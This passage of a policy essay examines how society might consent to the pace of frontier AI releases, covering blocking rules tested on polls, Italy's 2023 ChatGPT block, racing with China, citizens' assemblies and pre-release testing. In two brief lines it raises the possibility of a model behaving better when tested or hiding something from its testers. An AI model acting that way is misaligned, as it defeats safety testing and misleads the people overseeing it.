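It also leaves out the harm done by waiting. Suppose a new model would help researchers find treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. Delaying its release by a year for safety tests would lose those lives. If the tests cut the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in 10,000, they would save 100,000 lives on average, which would only match the loss. Waiting would save more lives than release only if the tests reduced the risk by more than that.

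The patients who died during that year wouldn't have consented to the delay, just as the people exposed to the disaster wouldn't have consented to the release. Requiring unanimous consent for each choice would forbid both, although one of them has to happen.

Majority rule avoids the deadlock but protects people much less, because every vote counts the same however much the voter stands to lose. If 51% of voters expected to gain from a model, they could approve it even if it ruined the other 49%. A majority in good health could also vote for a ten-year delay over the objections of everyone with a serious illness.

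### A rule for collective consent

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, looked for something between these extremes. In their model, each person ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. A rule then produces a list of options that have society's consent. The list may include all of them or none, and somebody chooses from it later. They give three reasons for leaving an option off:

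- Too few people accept it. The threshold depends on the subject, and might be 40% for one decision and 90% for another.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A clearly better option is available. For example, if everyone accepts one option, society shouldn't consent to another that some people reject.

Protecting minorities requires a rule about who can block what. A group that makes up a share *s* of the public can block an option if the options that every member prefers to it make up more than 1 − *s* of the total. In a village choosing among ten sites for a garbage dump, a group of 30% can block a site if all its members agree that at least eight others are better. The group can therefore block its two worst sites, but it can't veto the whole dump.

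The rule can be tested on two of the September AI polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but people agreed less about speed. That poll and CBS News's each offered four options: stop, slow down, keep the current pace or go faster.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% chose to stop or slow down, so 1 − *s* is 0.23. People who chose to slow down prefer that to the current pace, and those who chose to stop presumably do too. Slowing down is one of four options, a share of 0.25, which is just over 0.23, so the group can block the current pace if all its members reject it.

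In the CBS poll the group was 55%, so 1 − *s* is 0.45. One better option out of four is only 0.25, so the group couldn't block the current pace. If everyone in the group also preferred stopping to the current pace, they would have two better options out of four, or 0.50, and could block it, but the poll didn't ask about second choices.

| Option to block | Group | 1 − *s* | Share of options the whole group prefers | Can it block? |
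|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace (Quinnipiac) | 77% who chose stop or slow down | 0.23 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Current pace (CBS) | 55% who chose stop or slow down | 0.45 | 0.25, or 0.50 if all prefer stopping to the current pace | Depends on second choices |
| Going faster (CBS) | The same 55% | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Stopping (CBS) | 44% who chose the current pace or faster | 0.56 | 0.75 if all would rather speed up than stop | Yes |

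A blocking group with two options it prefers needs just over half the public, so not everyone in the CBS group has to agree. The 12% who chose to stop would need support from nearly nine in ten of the 43% who chose to slow down (more than 38 percentage points). That seems unlikely, because some people who want a slower pace would probably rather keep the current one than stop altogether. In the last row of the table, the rule protects a minority, because 44% could prevent a complete stop that the other 56% might accept.

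The most doubtful assumption behind these results is that people reject every option they didn't choose. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still find the current pace tolerable, and so couldn't help block it. Quinnipiac's group must stay above 75% to succeed with one better option, and it is only two points above that, which is less than the poll's margin of error. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer truthfully, but someone might exaggerate an objection if doing so could block something.

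The result can even depend on how a pollster divides up the options, which would give whoever writes the list a lot of power. If Quinnipiac had split "faster" into "a little faster" and "much faster", slowing down would have been one option in five, or 0.20, which is less than 0.23. The group could then no longer have blocked the current pace this way, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Dong and colleagues prefer a variant that solves part of this problem. It replaces *s* with the size of the blocking group divided by the number of people who accept the option. If 55% reject the current pace and 45% accept it, the result is about 1.2. Anything above 1 is enough to block, however many options there are, so any majority that really rejects an option can stop it. A group of 10% facing 90% who accept the option would get 0.11 instead of 0.10, so small minorities gain hardly any power.

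They tested their rules on data that included 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. Simple majority approval let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block in 50 cases. The original blocking rule let through an answer that fewer than half the people accepted in 52 cases. The variant made neither mistake. This is encouraging, but judging four answers is far easier than judging four possible speeds of AI deployment.

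The rule doesn't specify who belongs to the public. If everyone in the world took part, Americans would be 4% of the total and would need to prefer more than 96% of the options to the one they wanted to block. With four options, they could never block one, even if they were unanimous. Yet a US law could stop an American company from releasing a model anywhere, whether or not people in other countries agreed.

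### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so they can refuse deployment only on their own territory. Italy did this in spring 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model. A fault in March had also let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

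ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy at the start of April. On April 12 the Garante set conditions for its return, to be met by April 30, according to Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). The conditions covered transparency, the legal basis for training, and the rights of people whose data OpenAI held, including people who had never used the service. Fortune (2023) reported that by April 28 OpenAI said it had met the conditions and ChatGPT was back.

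Italy has less than 1% of the world's population, but within a month it had changed how a leading developer treated Italians. The block didn't delay the technology anywhere else, and the Garante said it did not want to hamper AI's development. No one had asked the Italian public. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the block, so some Italians were apparently trying to get around a refusal made on their behalf.

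The block also let economists measure the effects of a refusal. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian software developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. The figure, which people still quote, referred only to the chance that a developer with a listed employer or other organization would publish a new software release on a given day. That chance was about 2.4% before the block.

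The same researchers replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries to account for anything that affected all four, such as the approach of Easter. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers briefly produced more, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes.

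*Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that open-source developers in Italy were 6.4% less productive during the block and then returned to normal. The studies used different samples and measures, so they could both be right. Either way, the loss was modest and temporary. This is weak evidence about the effect of a block today, because ChatGPT was only a few months old then, other AI coding tools were still available, and models have since become far more useful.

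The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The court ruled that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI under the EU's data protection rules, but it didn't clear the company. Italy's power to refuse, like Denton's, depended on a larger political system, although Italy's block had already achieved its purpose.

### Models that nobody can recall

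Italy could block ChatGPT because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. These developers can stop offering the download, but they can't delete other people's copies.

Even a limited release can be irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered a model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted its weights online. No regulator could have undone the leak by ordering Meta to withdraw the model.

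A social license is supposed to be revocable, but permission to publish a model's weights can't be revoked in practice. The only useful time to refuse is before publication, and one country's refusal works only if every other country with a comparable model also refuses. After publication, a country could still forbid its banks and hospitals from using the model, and most would obey. Criminals wouldn't, so the ban would protect people better from a bad medical tool than from a cyberattack.

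Downloadable models therefore limit how long a refusal can last. Suppose the best of them trail the frontier by nine months. If a government blocked a new company-hosted model, its people could probably download something similar nine months later, provided developers elsewhere kept publishing at the same rate. The refusal would have given them that time to prepare. Some people still couldn't run the downloaded model, because large models need expensive computers.

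### The argument from China

President Trump objects that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of American adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. If one country delays and its rival doesn't, people in the country that delays may still face the risks and have less influence over the technology.

Game theory can show what the argument assumes. In this simplified example, two countries each choose to slow down or race, and higher numbers mean a better result for the country making the choice.

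| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race and gain a safe advantage | 4 | 1 |
| Race and risk losing control | 2 | 1 |

If winning brings a safe advantage, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 1, although each could have had 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation supporters of racing usually have in mind.

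Supporters of a slowdown can reply that an AI system nobody controls would be bad for the winner too. Winning is then worth only 2, and a country that expects its rival to slow down should do the same. If it thinks the chance of its rival slowing down is *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. Letting each side check on the other would raise *p*, so Amodei's proposed agreement with authoritarian governments would depend more on inspections than on goodwill.

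This reply will persuade only people who take loss of control seriously. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will still see a prisoner's dilemma, and the numbers aren't enough to settle that disagreement.

Another reply is that a country in the lead can wait for a while without falling behind. If American developers were eight months ahead, a three-month delay would leave them five months ahead, assuming Chinese developers didn't speed up. Followers also learn from the leader's products and published methods, so a slower leader might slow them too. But the months of lead used up by one delay aren't available for another, and a government that misjudged the size of its lead would find out too late.

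Competition between countries casts more doubt on whether public consent can affect the pace of deployment than on whether it should be sought. If the United States has to match China's pace, the Chinese government partly sets the pace for Americans, and the Chinese public has no more say than Americans do. Under the all-affected principle, people in both countries would have a claim to be asked, along with everyone in countries that aren't competing.

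The argument also applies more to development than to deployment. A government could delay a model's public release by six months while researchers kept working on the next one, and a rival would gain much less than it would from a complete halt. The developer would lose six months of sales, which help pay for that research. The public would have more time to prepare for the model, but no more control over what the company was building.

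## Could a consent procedure keep up with AI?

Finland took 17 years to find a municipality that would host its nuclear waste, but AI companies replace their best models within months. Between November 17 and December 11, 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released what it called its most powerful model yet, according to SmarterArticles' *The Governance Crisis*. If reviewing a model took as long as Finland's process, the review would still be underway long after people had stopped using the model.

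Ordinary consultations are too slow as well. In testimony to Congress, Noveck (2025) cited a British government estimate that 25 analysts need three months to process 30,000 responses. Canada consulted the public on its AI strategy in October 2025 and received more than 11,300 responses. It launched the strategy in June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

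AI can help collect people's answers faster. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in one week in 2025. But people still need time to learn about a model before they can judge it, and few would want to do that every month.

Facebook's experience suggests that people quickly tire of voting. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to some of its policies, and the result was binding if 30% took part. In the last vote, in 2012, about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, less than 0.1%. Most voters opposed the changes, which included ending the votes, but Facebook went ahead. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) blames low turnout for the experiment's failure.

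### Collingridge's dilemma

Asking people only once, before a technology spreads, would take less effort, but they would know little about what they were accepting. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw the suburbs that cars would create. By 1960 millions lived in those suburbs and couldn't get to work without driving.

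The think tank Demos Helsinki points out that in the early stages, developers may be the only people who know the likely effects. The public would then have to rely on information from companies that want to proceed. Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it changes rapidly, is hard to inspect and spreads across many sectors.

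Rapid change also has an advantage, because each new AI model gives society another chance to decide, whereas a town decides on a nuclear waste repository once. People can learn from the current model before they accept or refuse the next one. But that experience helps only if the next model has similar effects. Someone who was happy with a chatbot that drafted emails in 2023 had learned little from it about agents that could break into other companies' systems.

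### What citizens have told AI companies and governments

A deliberative forum gives a small group, usually chosen by lot, time to study a question before answering it. AI companies have experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Anthropic trained a model on their answers and found it less biased in some areas than its standard model. But in January 2026 the company published a new "constitution", the document that guides its models' behavior, written by a small internal team with advice from a few outside experts. Landemore criticizes Anthropic for not opening that process to the public.

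OpenAI also funded 10 teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the program, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. Meta involved more people, with over 6,000 from 32 countries discussing harassment in virtual reality in 2022. It then held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that in one of these forums, some opinions changed substantially after discussion while others didn't change at all.

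Universities, nonprofits and one county have organized more recent forums:

| Forum | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 residents, over four days | AI's place in society | 20 proposals, including an independent audit body |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | AI agents | Support for low-risk uses, and openness to riskier ones with safeguards |
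| Snohomish County, Washington, spring 2026 | 29 residents, over three weekends | The county government's use of AI | 35 recommendations with at least 80% support |
| Global Dialogues, round 9, 2026 | 1,103 people in 69 countries | AI and democracy | 36.6% thought AI could decide better for them than elected representatives |

The details come from the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and the Collective Intelligence Project, which cautions that its survey is not a representative poll.

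None of these accounts mentions a company or government that had to follow the results. Snohomish's councilmembers promised only to consider them. The organizers don't seem to have asked how quickly companies should release frontier models. The Swiss participants raised the subject themselves, writing that AI was perhaps developing too rapidly for politics to keep up. One Snohomish resident had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see that this was not an option.

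The Swiss participants reported a more favorable view of AI after the four days. It is hard to tell whether their views changed because they learned about AI or because the speakers were persuasive. A comparison group would help. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, compared 254 people who discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions in October 2025 with 340 people in control groups.

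### Do citizens know enough, and who writes the questions?

Some of the Snohomish participants didn't know what a large language model was when they arrived, while others worked with AI. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%. Others preferred a limit of 5%. Choosing a limit is a judgment about how much risk to accept, and ordinary people are entitled to make it, but they would need experts to define an error. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a transcript of a council meeting but disastrous in a system that helps answer emergency calls.

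Verhulst and Chwalisz cite a New York assembly on reusing data during the pandemic as proof that citizens can handle technical questions, given time and information. Verhulst co-founded the organization that convened that assembly, but the Snohomish recommendations support the same conclusion. Neither forum shows that citizens could judge whether a frontier model was hiding something from its testers.

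The people who organize a forum also influence what it can conclude. Snohomish's facilitators kept steering the discussion back to matters the county controlled, although several participants wanted to talk about data centers. Those residents wrote environmental recommendations in their own time and persuaded the facilitators to add them as an appendix. Canada's government asked how to speed up the safe adoption of AI, attract investment, and build trust. The digital rights group OpenMedia and many other organizations refused to answer what they called "biased questions".

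Meta and Microsoft were among the partners in Stanford's forum on AI agents. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, which helps prevent misleading answers but doesn't keep the question from being too narrow. Organizers of a forum meant to help companies develop better products are unlikely to ask whether those companies should wait a year.

A university that organizes an assembly can also have a stake in its outcome. The EPFL AI Center organized and helped pay for the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. The participants then proposed lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. They rated the center's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and the idea may well have been their own, but the proposal would have been more convincing if the organizer had nothing to gain from it.

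Choosing people by lot doesn't entirely prevent self-selection. The Swiss organizers invited 7,000 people, and 177 volunteered for all four days. The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the larger group who answered the survey. A weighted lottery corrected for education and partly for politics, but it couldn't include people who hadn't volunteered.

### Should everyone vote?

A referendum lets every voter take part, and a government can agree to be bound by the result. But a referendum takes months to organize, most voters won't spend days studying the question, and they can usually answer only yes or no. Austria's vote on its finished nuclear reactor also became partly a vote on the chancellor. Referendums are therefore better suited to rare decisions, such as whether a country should have a licensing system for AI.

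Ireland has combined the two methods. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban the next year. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Landemore wants to do something similar worldwide, in stages. First, AI models would consult as many people as possible and, within months, draft a statement of what people want from AI. People would improve the draft in online discussions, and slower national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly that could replace the draft. The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces that declaration, but governments can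 damage their reputations by ignoring it.

The first stage would be fast because AI would do the summarizing, but relying on AI is also its main weakness. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found AI models often have more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. The companies that control the models would also help summarize what the public thought of them.

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that an independent global assembly could help rivals trust one another to slow down. Evaluators whom AI companies bring in to judge risks against the companies' own limits can't give a foreign government that assurance. An assembly might be more trustworthy, but it would still need someone to inspect the laboratories.

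### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* that the signatories included Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

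Under this proposal, silence would count as refusal, a much stronger protection than any existing AI law offers. But the statement doesn't define public buy-in. Similar vagueness deterred wind farm developers in England, whereas a government that wanted superintelligence could exploit the statement's vagueness by announcing that the public had agreed.

In the institute's poll, nearly two thirds of Americans wanted developers to prove safety first. *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), reports that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But some of the majority might consider proof of safety enough, so the poll doesn't settle whether the public also wants a separate test of public support.

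A workable test would have to fix the question, the threshold, the date and the population in advance. Suppose a law required 60% support in a random poll of 1,000 people, and the true figure was 58%. By chance, about one poll in ten would still reach 60%. If supporters could commission a new poll every month, the chance of at least one passing within a year would be 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. Requiring two successful polls a year apart would make passing by chance much harder, and would also give people time to change their minds before developers built something that nobody could undo.

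### Setting the conditions in advance

A consent procedure could keep up with AI if citizens set requirements for all models in advance instead of judging each one. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at setting values and acceptable levels of risk, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions respected them. Assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy.

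One version could work like this:

1. A law forbids companies to release a frontier model until it has passed an independent check.
2. A panel of about 100 citizens, chosen by lot, spends several months hearing evidence and proposes conditions for release.
3. Technical experts turn the conditions into tests, and the panel confirms that the tests measure what it meant.
4. An independent body tests each new model. A model that fails has to wait until its developer fixes the problem.
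5. A new panel reviews the conditions every two years, or sooner if AI develops an ability that the previous panel didn't consider.

The citizens on the panel would choose how often a model may fail, and the experts would tell them how much testing that limit requires. Suppose the panel decides that a model may help with a request to build a biological weapon no more than once in 10,000 attempts. If testers make *n* attempts without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the limit holds once 0.9999^*n* falls to 0.05, which takes about 30,000 attempts. A limit of 5% would require only 59. Both figures assume that the attempts resemble what real users would try and that the model doesn't behave better because it is being tested.

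Even a strict check might not slow the pace of releases. If a company finished a model every three months and testing took two, each model would come out two months later, but the company would still release four a year. To slow the pace, the conditions would have to be hard to meet or include a minimum wait between major releases. Companies might respond to a minimum wait by making each release a bigger advance, so the panel might also need to limit how large each advance could be.

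Americans seem to like the idea of a check. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79% of 1,202 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025, and 84% of the Republicans among them, wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before deployment. The University of Maryland, which ran the survey, says respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favored the proposals. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found in June 2026 that 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. People who support a check won't necessarily accept every system that passes it, but if they had approved the procedure and its conditions, they would have consented to more than they do now.

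### Who would give the conditions force?

Congress could pass the necessary law, subject to the president's veto. The US Constitution limits who can appoint officials with significant federal authority, so a panel chosen by lot probably couldn't issue binding rules itself. Congress could instead require an agency to adopt the panel's conditions or explain publicly why it hadn't.

Frazier proposes a softer approach that uses government contracts. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would get three months of training and serve for two years. It would select three constitutions for AI models, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. A federal testing center would check how the resulting models performed. Companies could decline the contracts. The council would decide how models behaved but not when companies released them.

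Some politicians have proposed parts of the stronger version. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. In both plans, experts would do most of the work, and a citizens' panel would be an addition.

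No American law could stop a foreign company from releasing a model abroad or delete copies people had already downloaded. A law limited to deployment would also leave companies free to use dangerous models internally. No panel can set a condition for a danger nobody has imagined, so Collingridge's dilemma would remain, though regular reviews would make it less severe.

### How a company or president could get around them

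The first weak point is the list of models that need checking. Under a current executive order, the government asks developers of certain models for up to 30 days of access before release. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the director of the National Security Agency alone makes the final decision on which models the order covers. If one official had the same power under the new law, a president who opposed the law could appoint someone who would apply it to hardly any models.

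Companies might also gain control of the testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. They modeled it on American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a government agency oversees the stockbrokers' body, but no public regulator oversees the AI companies' version. If the companies pay the testers and write the tests, a citizens' panel could set strict conditions and never learn that the testers had applied them loosely.

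Lack of money could have the same effect. Kornbluh puts the federal AI testing center's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. An agency that small could fall behind on its tests, so the law would need a rule for missed deadlines. If companies could release a model once the deadline passed, they would benefit from keeping the agency weak, but if they had to keep waiting, a hostile government could block a harmless model by doing nothing.

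Kornbluh suggests that rules written into the law should take effect automatically when an agency misses its deadline for setting standards, as Congress did for hazardous waste. That would stop an agency from ignoring the panel's conditions indefinitely. Kornbluh would also let citizens sue to enforce the rules, so they wouldn't have to wait for the agency to act if a company released an untested model.
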